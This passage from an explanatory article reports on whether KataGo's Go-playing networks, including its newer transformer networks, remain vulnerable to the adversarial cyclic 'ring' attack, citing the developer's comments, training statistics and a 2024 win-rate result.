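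Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of ring positions it used to get wrong, but that "from a fundamental research perspective, the issue is still unsolved". He expects the network will still misjudge some large ring because there are so many possible combinations. The interview is undated and may predate KataGo's newest networks.

KataGo's training project has continued to grow. Its site lists more than 95 million training games, and a large new network for volunteers to use in self-play was announced there in April 2026. The site also counted 132,971 new games in one week. If 0.3% of them started from ring positions, that would be about 400 such games a week.

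None of the updates on the site, which run from January 2022 to April 2026, mentions rings or adversarial training. The May 2026 release notes for KataGo version 1.16.5 list bug fixes and better support for Apple computers first. The practice may have continued anyway, because Wu discussed the earlier defences in chat channels and on Reddit instead of in the site's updates.

The biggest recent change is to the network itself. KataGo has released networks based on transformers, according to *Transformers are here*, a notice from AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis. AI Sensei says the new networks make its analysis significantly stronger at about the same speed, "with fewer misreads in complicated fights". The company has a commercial interest in saying so, and the notice doesn't mention rings.

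The earlier vision transformer's result is a reason to doubt that the new design removes the weakness by itself. But the new networks are different and may also have learned from KataGo's collection of ring positions, so we can't tell from that result how they would do. Ke Jie claimed in August 2026 that people can beat the best current programs, but 三言财经's account of his claim doesn't name a KataGo version, so we can't tell from that either.

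Nobody appears to have published a test of the cyclic attack against KataGo's transformer networks, with either an old adversary or one trained against them. The latest published result against an official network is the 56% win rate from 2024.
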